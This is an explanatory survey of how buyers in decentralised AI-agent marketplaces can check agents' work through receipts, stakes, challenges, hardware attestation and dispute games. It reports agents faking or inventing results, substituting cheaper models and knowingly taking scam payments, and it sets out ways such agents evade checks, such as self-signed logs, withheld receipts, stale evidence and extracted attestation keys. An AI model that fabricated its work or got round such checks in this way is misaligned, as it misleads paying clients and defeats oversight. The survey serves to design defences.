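# Verifying the work of AI agents in decentralised marketplaces: receipts, challenges and independent reproduction

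## What is sold, how it is faked and what the three checks do

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. It calls tools, runs code and, if it has a wallet, makes and receives payments. In a decentralised marketplace, such agents sell work to strangers, and anyone may list or buy a service. The rules are written into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that hold money and transfer it when a coded condition is met. The provider is the agent that sells the work, or that agent's operator. The client is the person or agent that orders and pays for the work, and a verifier is any party that checks the result.

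Markets of this kind exist, though most payments in them are tiny. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 66.1 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between March and August 2026. All of the payments used x402, a protocol in which a web server quotes a price and the buyer's program pays before it gets an answer. They totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent, so the usual purchase is a single request for data or computation, and ten-dollar experiments are rare.

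"Decentralised" means that no operator is responsible for the sale. On an ordinary freelance site, a company holds the buyer's money and can refund it, knows sellers by their bank accounts and can ban them, and has staff who settle disputes. A smart contract does none of this unaided. It cannot tell a real experiment from an invented one, it deals with account addresses rather than people, and, as *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) points out, correcting an answer afterwards does not reverse a settled payment. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, draw the contrast with a company like OpenAI, which customers can trust partly because it has a reputation to lose. A market without such a company needs another way to refund buyers, ban sellers and settle disputes.

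### One job, from order to payment

Suppose a client offers $10 to an agent that will test an open language model on 1,000 chemistry questions and report the score. The client specifies the model, its version, the questions and the scoring rule, and the provider replies with a signed quote. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check against the matching public key. It proves that the key holder approved exactly this text, but not that the text is true. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a signature from a wallet address also carries no information about what the agent behind it can do.

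With x402, the client pays first. *TessPay* (2026) rejects this order for high-value jobs, where the client needs a verified result before any funds move. The alternative is escrow, in which the client locks the $10 in a contract that pays the provider if a stated condition holds and otherwise refunds the client. The provider often has to lock up money too. The contract returns this deposit, called a stake, unless someone shows that the provider cheated. In that case the provider loses some or all of it, which is usually called slashing.

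The provider now runs the test and, before anyone checks the work, publishes a commitment, which is a hash of its 1,000 raw answers. A hash function turns any file into a short string. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string. The commitment therefore fixes the answers without revealing them, and the provider cannot change answer 412 without detection after learning that a verifier is about to re-run question 412. A hash of the score alone would not hide it, since anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and compare. Adding random characters to the score before hashing prevents this. The provider delivers the answers and the score with a receipt, a signed record that ties the action, its inputs and its outputs to a time and a signer. The prototype in *Agent-OSI* (2026) follows much the same steps on a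 local test blockchain, from a signed quote and escrow to delivery with a signed hash of the execution log.

Payment can then follow what *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls an optimistic model. The contract treats the work as good unless the client challenges it within a set period (the challenge window) and posts a bond matching the provider's stake. If no algorithm can settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or slashes the stake. Other designs let anyone challenge the work. Still others use independent reproduction, in which a verifier repeats a random sample of the work and compares the results without waiting for a complaint.

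### Five frauds

The provider can skip the work and report a plausible score without running the test. Current models will take money for nothing if someone sets them up to do so. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had ten off-the-shelf models play the seller in a "free item, just pay delivery" scam, using a plain prompt and no jailbreak. In 133 cases the selling model knew it was running a scam and took the payment anyway. All 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total to run.

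A provider can also substitute a cheaper model. In Zhang and Wang's example, a client orders an analysis from Llama2-70B, but the provider uses the much smaller Llama2-13B and keeps the difference in cost. Only a check of the work itself could catch this, because monitoring payments does not reveal it. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested fraud detectors on twenty kinds of payment fraud, including a silent downgrade at full price. They found the downgrade invisible at every level they modelled, from the buying agent's reasoning to the settlement record. Their detectors flagged 4% of the downgraded sessions and 6.5% of the clean ones.

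A provider can also invent results. It might answer 100 questions and make up the results for the other 900, or run the whole test, score 61 and report 74. This overlaps with not doing the work, since a provider that runs nothing has to invent something. But a provider that never runs the test leaves no calls in anyone's log, whereas one that runs it and changes the score leaves genuine calls.

Agents can deliver real work that is worthless to the client. A client who makes a vague request for "an experiment on chemical reasoning" may get a correct score on questions that every model passes, or a copy of a published result. Tomašev and colleagues list open-ended research among the tasks that are hard to verify. Vaguer orders leave more room for worthless results.

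Last, a provider can fake demand by opening a second account, ordering a job from itself, paying, and approving the result. Later clients see 5,000 completed jobs and mistake them for a track record. Ramji and colleagues point out that a payment between two accounts of the same owner costs only the transaction fee, because the money comes back, whereas a payment to an outsider also costs its full value. On x402 the provider may avoid even the fee. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) observes that the intermediary submitting the payment covers it, and that nothing on the blockchain marks who controls an account. The 66.1 million payments above therefore show that money moved, but not how many buyers were independent of the sellers.

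What each of the three checks could catch, in principle:

| Fraud | Signed receipt | Challenge | Independent reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work not done | Yes, if someone other than the provider signs it | Yes, if a challenger repeats the job or finds the gap in the record | Yes, unless the made-up result happens to be right |
| Cheaper model substituted | Only if the signer can vouch for which model ran | Yes, if the challenger can run the promised model | Yes, if the two models differ by more than chance variation |
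| Results invented | Yes, if it covers the raw outputs and someone else signs it | Yes, if a challenger has the raw outputs or repeats the job | Yes, if the false figures lie outside chance variation |
| Work done but worthless | No | Only if the contract makes usefulness a ground for dispute | No, the same worthless result comes back |
| Demand faked by self-trading | No, the signatures are genuine | Rarely, since neither side of the trade will object | No |

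Receipts are weak evidence when a provider signs its own log, because the signature shows only that the provider stands by its account. The provider can also leave entries out. It could run the chemistry test five times and hand over only the one flattering receipt. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) notes that signatures make a log authentic but do not stop whoever runs it from deleting entries. It proposes anchoring the log's hashes on a blockchain, which works only for entries whose hashes are anchored.

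### How often a verifier has to look

Nobody needs to check every job. It is enough that cheating pays worse than honest work, and the rate this takes follows from a short calculation. Let R be the payment, c the cost of doing the work honestly, S the stake, and p the probability that a verifier checks the job, with a check that never errs. An honest provider earns R − c. A provider that does nothing keeps R if nobody looks and loses S if somebody does, so on average it earns (1 − p)R − pS, which is the same as R − p(R + S). Honesty pays at least as well when

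p(R + S) ≥ c.

A cheat who is caught forfeits R + S, so p has to be at least c/(R + S). With R = 10, c = 8 and S = 20, that is 8/30, or about 27%. Without the stake it would be 80%. Zhang and Wang derive the same condition for networks that re-run a random sample of model outputs, but they also consider a cheat who controls a share r of the machines from which the protocol chooses one to do the re-run. The threshold then becomes c/((1 − r)(R + S)), which is about 36% at r = 1/4.

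The bracket also shows why a check must be able to lead to a penalty. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service for verifiable model runs, includes "light audits", in which a few machines re-run a published answer but cannot slash anyone. Such an audit takes neither R nor S from a cheat, so it deters cheating only to the extent that a failed audit leads to a full challenge.

A provider that cheats by substituting a cheaper model still pays c′ to run it, so it gains less from cheating and the condition becomes p(R + S) ≥ c − c′. With c′ = 5, a checking rate of 10% is enough. Substitution is therefore easier to deter than doing no work at all, provided the check can detect it, but a check will miss a model that gives nearly the same answers. Deterrence is harder when the provider has another stake in the result, for example when an operator owns the model under test. If an accepted false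 score is worth 100 in total to that operator, Zhang and Wang's more general condition requires a rate of 82%.

If each check means running the whole experiment again, a check rate of p = 27% costs $2.13 per job on average, which is more than the honest provider's $2 profit. Human review is too expensive for trades worth a few cents. Srivastava and Paul put the cost of one review at 143 times the median payment in their data. (Whether a verifier has any reason to check when cheating is rare is the verifier's dilemma, discussed with open challenges below.) A bigger stake saves money by lowering the check rate needed to deter cheating. *AME* (2026), a simulation study of how AI markets might reward contributors, recommends a stake of seven times the reward with a 10% audit rate, and in the example here S = 70 does bring the threshold to exactly 10%. But with staking and 10% audits alone, the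 honesty rate among the study's simulated agents, which learn by trial and error, ended at 89%.

Real checks err. Say a check catches a cheat with probability q and wrongly condemns honest work with probability f. The honest provider now loses pf(R + S) on average and the cheat loses pq(R + S), so the condition is

p(q − f)(R + S) ≥ c.

With q = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the required rate rises only from 27% to 33%. I think the worse problem, which the formula leaves out, is that honest providers may not want to take part. At a rate of 33%, they lose $1 per job to false alarms, which is half their profit.

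Raising the stake S does not reduce an honest provider's expected loss to false alarms. At the lowest checking rate that still deters cheating, that loss is cf/(q − f), which does not depend on S because a bigger stake allows fewer checks but makes each false alarm cost more. If f rises to 0.2, the loss becomes $2.29 on a $2 profit. Honest providers then leave, whatever the stake, and only a higher price or a better check brings them back. The risk also builds up over time. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026) models participants who must pass a series of audits to collect a reward, and finds the same problem for genuine participants. With f = 0.1 and a third of jobs checked, an honest provider has only about an even chance of completing twenty jobs without a wrongful verdict.

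The share of jobs that must be checked also depends on how a design accounts for false alarms. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural-network computations, charges the honest provider for them at a flat rate, whether or not a check takes place, and lets a cheat keep the payment but not the stake. With the same numbers, those rules would require checks on 56% of jobs. TAO's own tests produced no false alarms under its tighter error limits, so the difference matters little there, but it would matter in a system that relies on a language model's judgement to verify work.

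### Why the stake is all that is left

In most trades, a cheat who is caught loses their reputation and all future business, as well as the payment and deposit. If that future business is worth V, the condition for a perfect check becomes p(R + S + V) ≥ c. For an established firm, V is much larger than the other terms. At V = 130, checking one job in twenty would satisfy the condition.

A provider that can open a new account for the price of a transaction fee has no such V at risk. It can cheat, abandon the account and return as a newcomer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore makes persistent identity a precondition for any reputation mechanism. The provider can also run many accounts at once and present them as separate parties. These Sybil identities can vote for and review one another and, if the protocol doesn't prevent it, verify one another's work.

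Chishti and colleagues suggest putting agents with no history on probation, with higher stakes or sandboxed tasks, so that a good record takes effort to rebuild and is worth protecting. But an agent can build a record through self-trading for little more than the fees. Ramji and colleagues partly remedy this by rating a provider only through chains of payments that start from providers the buyer already uses, which forces a faker to spend real money with outsiders. In their simulations, manipulating the rating cost about 20% of what the targeted buyers spend, compared with 0.9% for a standard recommendation rule. However, the rating only predicts whom a buyer will pay next and provides no evidence that anyone's experiment was correct.

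So where identities are free and records are cheap, V is close to zero and the deterrent is money the provider has already deposited. A stake for each account at least makes Sybil identities expensive to hold. *AgentCity* (2026) requires a default stake of 1,000 units of its currency at registration, so a hundred accounts tie up 100,000. It also requires a further stake for each task. Honest newcomers have to lock up money too. In the example, a provider must stake $20 to earn $2, or $70 if the market checks only one job in ten.

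## Signed receipts for tool calls (NABAOS)

When a language model uses a tool, it writes a request, and a surrounding program called the runtime carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model then writes its report, but nothing forces the report to match the result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NABAOS, a system from March 2026 in which the runtime signs a receipt for every tool call and a verification engine compares the model's claims with the receipts before the user sees the report.

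### From tool call to checked claim

Take the chemistry test again, and suppose the agent has two tools. One sends a batch of 100 questions to the model under test, and the other lists the questions which that model answered correctly. When the agent requests a call, the runtime executes it in a sandbox and writes a receipt with a unique identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the raw output and the time. It adds the number of results and a few facts, such as names or prices, which it extracts from the output by fixed rules. Then it signs:

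signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

HMAC mixes a secret key into a hash, so only someone with the key can compute the right value. The runtime gives the agent's model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key.

The model writes its answer and tags each claim with an identifier and a type of evidence. Basu takes the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified knowledge by its source: direct observation, inference, comparison, testimony and, for later thinkers, absence. The engine looks up each cited receipt, recomputes the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts. For an inference, it checks only that the premises appear in the receipts. The user gets the answer with a trust label, from "fully verified" down to "ungrounded".

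Suppose the agent sends nine batches, stops, and reports that the tenth scored 58 out of 100, citing receipt r-10. The runtime never issued r-10, so the lookup fails and the engine flags the claim as an invented call. The agent's model cannot forge the receipt because it lacks the key.

Now suppose all ten batches ran and the second tool returned a list of 610 correct answers, but the agent reports 740. The cited receipt exists and has a valid signature, but its result count is 610, so the engine flags the mismatch.

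Basu writes that changing the result count invalidates the signature, but the formula doesn't include the count or the extracted facts among the signed fields. Someone who could edit stored receipts without knowing the key could change 610 to 740, and the signature would still verify. Anyone with the raw output could check it against the signed hash and recount the answers. Adding the two fields to the signed string would close this gap.

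### Results on planted errors

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish, each with a user's request, the output of simulated tools and an agent's response. The response was correct in 600 of them. Basu planted errors of six types in the other 1,200, with 200 scenarios per type.

| Planted error | What the engine checks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Call that never ran | Whether the cited receipt exists | 94.2% |
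| "Nothing found" when the tool had results | Whether the recorded count is zero | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact, such as a name or a price | The facts in the receipt | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | The count in the receipt | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | The model's own tag and the recorded facts | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | Whether a fetch took place, and the page itself | 78.4% |

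Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, false alarms on 4% of correct responses and 12 milliseconds of added delay. The best alternative, a classifier trained on features of the response, caught 68% with 10% false alarms. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught 45% and took three to five seconds.

The headline figure does not match the table, whose six rates average 87%. Every type of error is equally common, so the overall rate should also be 87%. The test also favours the system, because Basu planted invented calls by inserting identifiers that matched no tool output, which is exactly what the engine checks for. A real agent might describe a call without citing anything, or cite a genuine receipt for something else. Basu acknowledges that real errors may differ from planted ones. The paper names models only when it reports how often they tagged their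 claims as instructed (about 92% for Claude, 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for open-weight models), so readers can learn little from the detection rates about how often any particular agent fabricates.

This check needs so few resources that it could run on every job, but its false alarms would then matter more. If an honest provider lost both the $10 payment and the $20 stake from the earlier example at each false alarm, a 4% false-alarm rate would cost it an average of $1.20 per job, out of a $2 profit. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone loses a stake.

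Basu's title contrasts receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm that a computation ran correctly without repeating it or seeing its private inputs. Basu cites minutes of proving time per query for one such system, zkAgent, and a slowdown of thousands of times for another, zkLLM, but did not run either in the experiments. Besides being slow, a proof of this kind shows only that a particular model produced a particular output, which may still be false. Receipts let a verifier check whether the output matches what the tools returned. They do not show which model wrote the answer, so they cannot replace a proof when the client is worried that a cheaper model was substituted.

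### When the seller holds the key

Basu designed NABAOS for personal assistants, where the user trusts the runtime and worries about the model. In a marketplace the runtime usually belongs to the provider, and the design fails in two ways.

The first problem is that the client cannot check the signature, because verifying an HMAC means recomputing it with the secret key. If the provider shares the key, the client can check receipts but can also forge them. A receipt then proves nothing to an arbitrator, because either side could have made it.

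The second is a weakness of any log that a provider signs itself. The provider can invent 1,000 answers and compute a valid signature without calling the model once. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) makes this objection to NABAOS, arguing that its receipts do not protect against a dishonest operator because the runtime is on the agent's side of the trust boundary.

NABAOS also covers agents whose internal calls the runtime cannot observe, as when a client buys from a stranger. It fetches every cited web page again, repeats deterministic calculations, looks for inconsistent dates and compares important claims with other sources. These checks are a limited form of independent reproduction and need no receipt. They take 200 to 500 milliseconds, and re-fetching caught 78.4% of invented web addresses.

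### Public keys

The public-key signatures described earlier solve the first problem, because clients can check them without being able to forge them. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies receipts of this kind. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Farley submitted it as an individual and the IETF lists no publication stream for it, so it is a proposal, not a standard.

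The draft first puts a receipt's data into a fixed order and format, so that two programs hashing the same data get the same hash. It also forbids a verifier to rely on a public key included in the receipt, because a forger can generate a new key pair, sign a false receipt and include the matching public key, and the signature will verify. The verifier must get the key elsewhere, such as from the issuer's authenticated website, and trust that channel.

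None of this stops a provider from signing false receipts with its own, properly published key. Farley deals with a related trick, in which a receipt cites evidence from a seemingly independent authority but the issuer signed that evidence too. Under the draft, verifiers count such evidence only if its key belongs to someone outside the issuer's control, and a different key is not enough to show that. Where accounts are free, a provider can create as many "independent" authorities as it wants.

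### Signatures from the tool's owner

Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the service sign the receipt instead of the caller's side. An agent that calls a service presents an authorisation token containing a public encryption key. The service does the work, hashes the input and output, encrypts the receipt to that key and signs it. It then publishes the signed receipt in a public log that outside witnesses countersign, so that nobody can rewrite old entries without being noticed. The holder of the matching private key later finds the receipts in the log and decrypts them. Creating a receipt takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computation, and checking one takes about 0.28.

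For the chemistry test, the company that hosts the open model would sign each call. An agent that skipped 900 questions would have no receipts for them and could not forge any. In Sello, the encryption key belongs to the agent's owner, which in a marketplace would normally be the provider. The client would have to issue the job's token with its own key inside to get the receipts without the provider choosing which ones to pass on.

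The client now has to trust the service. Figuera assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest, and notes that a service colluding with the operator can sign receipts for calls that never happened. A service can also re-sign an old event as a new one. Sello merges receipts if every field matches, with timestamps compared to the second, so it doesn't catch a replay with a later timestamp. Service keys come from a registry that a trusted operator signs, which brings back a central party. Adoption is a bigger obstacle because services have little reason to issue these receipts, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. If the provider runs the model on its own machine, there is no outside service to sign a receipt.

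### Attestation by secure hardware

When work runs on a machine the provider owns or rents, the hardware can do the signing. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of what code it is running.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a hardware-isolated area to show that an agent's answers passed through a published safety filter. As the program loads, the hardware records a hash of its code. After the run, the program hashes the input and response together, and the hardware signs both hashes to produce an attestation. The user then hashes the published code and compares the result with the recorded hash. The provider's agent stays secret because it enters the isolated area later, as private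 data. In tests on Amazon's cloud, verification caught all 10 changes to the filter's code and all 200 changes to the attestation or the response. The same method could show that a published scoring script ran on the client's 1,000 questions.

It adds 25% to 38% to response times. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one. That matters little for a ten-dollar experiment, but a provider charging one cent per call would need about twenty calls an hour to cover the machine's cost.

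An attestation also covers less than it seems to. Jin and colleagues got every model response from an outside service, so their attestation covered the code that made the request but not the model that answered it. *Omega*, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), also covers the models, the agent's code, the user's input and the result. Even then, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a client can learn only that some program ran unaltered from a hash of secret code. The survey suggests letting a language model inspect the code inside the protected area and publish a score tied to its hash, but the client would then also have to trust that model's judgement. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an attested agent can still acquire new tools without telling anyone, and that separate attestations do not form a tamper-evident record of work that passes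 between agents.

The client also has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the attestation keys. An attacker with these keys can run AI workloads outside the protected area and still present them as protected. The attack requires access to the hardware, which is hard to get in a guarded data centre, but a provider that owns the computer already has it. A market could accept only machines in large data centres, but the client would then depend on a cloud company, as Jin and colleagues depend on Amazon.

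### Genuine receipts in the wrong place

A provider may not need to forge anything, because it can attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim. For the chemistry test, it could submit answers from a smaller model (wrong source), a receipt from another client's job (substitution), or last month's results for a model that has since changed (stale evidence). Each could look right to someone who read only the answers.

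*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tested these three cases in computer networks. In its system, EvidenceNet, each agent configures one router, and a trusted program called the broker collects evidence that the whole network works. The broker ties every piece of evidence to a request, a router, a command and a hash of the output. It also numbers the network's state and raises the number after every successful configuration command, so older evidence no longer counts.

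The researchers replayed each of three successful runs three times under each condition. A check of the evidence's content alone accepted all 27 sets with wrong-source, substituted or stale records. EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected all 27 and accepted all nine clean sets. In the stale cases, the evidence predated a fault that had since broken the network, so accepting it would have meant approving a failure.

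Language models did much worse at spotting bad evidence. Zhang and colleagues prepared 24 altered sets with defects that the fixed rules did not cover but that were visible in the text, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as a router's raw output. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each examined every set three times and accepted all of them. A small rule-based checker written for the four kinds of planted defect rejected all 24. The checker would miss a fifth kind, and stronger models might do better. Still, a marketplace should at least write rules for the defects it can define in advance and not leave them to a model's judgement.

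EvidenceNet depends on an honest broker and routers that report truthfully. In a marketplace, the provider cannot act as the broker. Zhang and colleagues note that signing the records would not make them true.

A receipt can also end up attached to a claim it does not support. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) hash together the exact words of a claim, the passage cited for it, the version of the source, and the sequence of actions that led to the claim. Their check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one of these for something from elsewhere. When the citation and the action log were separate, a check caught only 18% of the claims moved from one place to another, or 23% when both carried the same run number. This method also assumes that whoever records the actions is honest.

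### Tying the receipt to the payment and the file

A client also needs to link the evidence to the payment and the delivered file. AgentMarket, the prototype in *Agent-OSI*, does this with two identifiers. The request hash is a hash of the client's exact order, and the quote ID is derived from that hash and the provider's signed quote. The provider accepts an escrow payment only if it matches both identifiers, the two parties, the amount and the deadline. After doing the work, the provider signs a record containing both identifiers, the payment's transaction number, a hash of the execution log and the address of the output file. The address is derived from the file's content, so a different file would have a different address.

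With these links, a provider cannot use one payment receipt for two orders, or swap the file after signing without leaving a mismatch. In the chemistry test, a receipt for last month's order would carry the wrong request hash. But the provider could still copy last month's answers into a new file and sign a new log for them, because providers in AgentMarket sign their own logs.

The prototype protects the provider less well. It puts the output on a public file network, where anyone with the address can download it before the escrow pays out. *Agent-OSI* proposes encrypting the file and releasing the key when the escrow condition is met, but the prototype does not do this.

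The links cost little because negotiation and delivery stay off the blockchain. The prototype used about 159,000 units of gas (the measure of computation that a blockchain charges for) per paid session, 51% less than a version that stored more of the session on-chain. In tests on a local chain, confirming the payment took about 1.8 seconds, while generating an image took 4.1 seconds. For a small data request, confirmation accounted for 98% of the delay. This design is a poor fit for the one-cent calls that dominate x402 unless the market settles many of them together.

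### What a valid receipt leaves unproved

A valid receipt does not show that the log is complete. In Farley's draft, each receipt can include a hash of the one before it, so removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain. But removing the last few leaves a shorter chain that still verifies, and the last receipt is often the one a provider would most like to hide. *CATP* (2026), which describes signed records of agents' permissions, has the same limit because its evidence covers only entries up to the selected one. Chaining also does not stop a provider from running the test five times and handing over only one favourable receipt, since each run can start a new chain.

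Farley suggests that the issuer sign the number of receipts and the hash of the last one, and store this where it cannot later change it, such as on a blockchain. The public registry discussed later stores records of checks this way. But the issuer must publish the total before it knows which receipts it wants to hide, and a total for one chain doesn't cover the other four. Receipts from the tool's owner help more, provided all the calls go through that owner and the client can retrieve every record. Figuera warns that a log operator could return ten valid receipts and withhold another ten. A client can guard against this by downloading the whole log or querying several logs, though this adds overhead. An action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt in any log.

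A receipt also does not show that an action was needed. If the client pays per call, a provider can put every chemistry question to the model three times and bill for 3,000 calls, all with genuine receipts. A fixed price for the job removes this incentive. Some receipts do not show that the action took place. Farley's access receipts record only that a policy allowed a call, and the draft requires a separate receipt, issued afterwards, to show that the call ran and what it returned.

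Finally, a receipt does not show that the output is good. In Basu's tests, 98.7% of "fully verified" claims were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned bad data. Hu and colleagues wrote 16 misleading claims with genuine citations. A simple word-matching rule accepted all 16 because each claim shared enough words with the passage it cited. The rule would treat "model A beat model B" and "model B beat model A" the same, since they contain the same words. A stricter rule that also checked for contradictions still accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a larger test.

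Successful actions do not guarantee a successful job either. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 sets of network commands, of which 32 achieved the intended result. A judge that saw only the commands and their immediate responses could not confirm any of the 32 successes and rejected all 45. EvidenceNet checked the network afterwards and classified all 45 correctly. For the chemistry test, the equivalent is to examine the answers or rerun some of the questions. Receipts make this easier by establishing what to compare. Whether the score was worth $10 is a separate question. *Agent-OSI* leaves complaints about quality to a dispute process with deadlines, rules of evidence and an arbitrator, but does not specify such a process.

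## Open challenges and the cost of checking (opML)

Signed receipts can establish which answers the provider delivered, but someone still has to check whether the promised model produces those answers. Some versions of the optimistic approach described earlier let anyone do this, and a contract settles any dispute by running a tiny part of the computation. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to neural networks.

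The contract cannot run the model itself because every computer on a blockchain repeats every contract's work. Multiplying just two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices would use over 3 billion gas, far more than Ethereum allows in a block. In opML, the provider therefore runs the model on its own hardware and posts the result with a stake. Any verifier can repeat the run and, if the result differs, put up a stake and dispute it. If nobody disputes the result before the challenge window closes, it becomes final.

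### Halving the dispute

To settle disputes, Conway and colleagues divide a run into numbered states of a simple virtual machine. Each state is the complete contents of the machine's memory, and executing one instruction produces the next state. Each side in the dispute uses a Merkle tree to reduce a state to one short string. It hashes the pieces of memory, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. The root commits that side to the entire contents of memory, and a short list of hashes is enough to prove what any one piece contained.

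Suppose the provider and a challenger agree on the starting state, which holds the model and a chemistry question, but not on the final one. The challenger publishes its root for the state halfway through. If the provider agrees with it, their runs diverge somewhere in the second half, and if not, in the first. Each further round halves the disputed stretch until one step remains. A run of n steps takes log2(n) rounds, rounded up, so 2^32 steps (about 4.3 billion) take 32 rounds. The contract then executes the disputed step on the last state both sides accepted and compares the result with their claims. A party that misses a deadline loses the dispute.

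*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) works through a four-step computation. Both sides have the same values after steps 1 and 2 but different ones after step 3. The contract runs step 3 on the agreed value from step 2 and checks whose result matches. This identifies the cheat without running step 4 to compute the final answer.

A language model is too big for this simple virtual machine, which can address only 4 GB of memory and cannot use a graphics processor. The 7-billion-parameter model in opML takes up about 26 GB. The two sides therefore play the game twice. They first keep halving the list of the network's large operations, such as matrix multiplications, until they find the one they disagree on. They can run these operations on ordinary hardware. They then run only the disputed operation in the virtual machine and halve its list of instructions in the same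 way. With 2^10 operations of 2^22 instructions each, they still need 32 halvings, but only the last 22 use the virtual machine. Publishing 15 intermediate states per round instead of one would cut the number of rounds from 32 to 8. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that the virtual machine must still update the hash tree at every write to memory, and that it cannot do parts of a large matrix multiplication in parallel.

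The idea of open challenges comes from refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for a client with a weak computer and two powerful servers, at least one of them honest. If the servers disagree, the client repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until it finds the step where they diverge, then runs that step itself. *Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) explains that a blockchain contract can take the client's place, but that anyone may take part because the contract has no fixed pair of servers. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposed such a system, Truebit, for Ethereum. Optimistic rollups, which process a blockchain's transactions elsewhere and post only the results, protect billions of dollars this way.

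Open challenges are attractive because one honest challenger is enough, however many others collude. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each verifier has a 50% chance of being malicious, ten verifiers give a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. This assumes that the ten are independent and that an honest verifier actually checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner found the second assumption unrealistic. They argued that in a large public system, most likely nobody will keep spending computing time on checks without being paid.

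### The verifier's dilemma

If providers never cheat, checking their work is a waste of money. If nobody checks, cheating pays. Conway and colleagues model this verifier's dilemma as a game between one provider and one verifier, with five quantities:

- C is the cost of running the computation, the same for both.
- B is the provider's gain from cheating undetected.
- S is the stake the provider loses if caught.
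- R is the verifier's reward for a successful challenge (not the payment for the job, as in the first section's formulas).
- L is the verifier's loss if a false result stands.

Each cell gives the verifier's payoff first and the provider's second:

| | Provider cheats | Provider is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | R − C, −S | −C, −C |
| Verifier does not check | −L, B | 0, −C |

If C is less than R + L and S is more than C, no pair of fixed choices is stable. A verifier who expects cheating will check, a provider who expects a check will be honest, and a verifier who expects honesty will stop checking. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

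Let p_c be the probability that the provider cheats. Checking earns the verifier p_c·R − C on average, and not checking earns −p_c·L. The two are equal when

p_c = C/(R + L).

Let p_v be the probability that the verifier checks. Cheating earns the provider (1 − p_v)B − p_v·S, and honesty earns −C. These are equal when

p_v = (B + C)/(B + S).

The theorem in *opML* gives the second result as (B + C)/(R + S), but the paper's payoff table and proof give B + S.

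Suppose that for the chemistry test C = 8, B = 10, S = 20 and L = 4, and that the contract pays R = 16 of the stake to the challenger and destroys the rest. The provider then cheats on 8/20 = 40% of jobs, and the verifier checks 18/30 = 60%. Since the two choices are independent, 16% of all jobs end with a false result that nobody challenges.

The payoff table leaves out the provider's fee for honest work. If an honest provider also earned $10, and a cheat gained nothing beyond that fee, the checking rate would fall to 8/30, or 27%, the same threshold as in the first section. The market set the rate there, but here the verifier decides whether to check, and with these numbers it has a reason to do so only if at least 40% of results are false.

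Changing one thing at a time, with payoffs as in the table, gives these results:

| Change | Cheating | Checking | False results that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 16% |
| Stake S = 80, reward still 16 | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Stake S = 80, reward R = 64 | 12% | 20% | 9% |
| Gain from cheating B = 100 | 40% | 90% | 4% |
| Verifier has nothing to lose, L = 0 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Cost C = 4 | 20% | 47% | 11% |

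Cheating falls only if the reward rises, the verifier's loss (L) rises, or checking becomes cheaper. The stake and the gain from cheating affect how often the verifier checks, but not how often the provider cheats. Quadrupling the stake without raising the reward doubles the number of false results that stand, because the verifier can check less often and still keep the provider indifferent between cheating and working honestly. In an open market, L is realistically zero, because a stranger who ignores a job loses nothing.

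Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse a nearly identical game and find that more verifiers make cheating more likely, because those who discover the same false claim share the reward. In their example, the probability of a false claim rises from about 0.9 in a million with one verifier to 3.4 with twelve. The probabilities are this small because the example assumes that a check costs $1 and the deposit is $1 million. In the chemistry example, the reward is only twice the cost of the check, so a design that protects a rollup may do little to protect a ten-dollar job.

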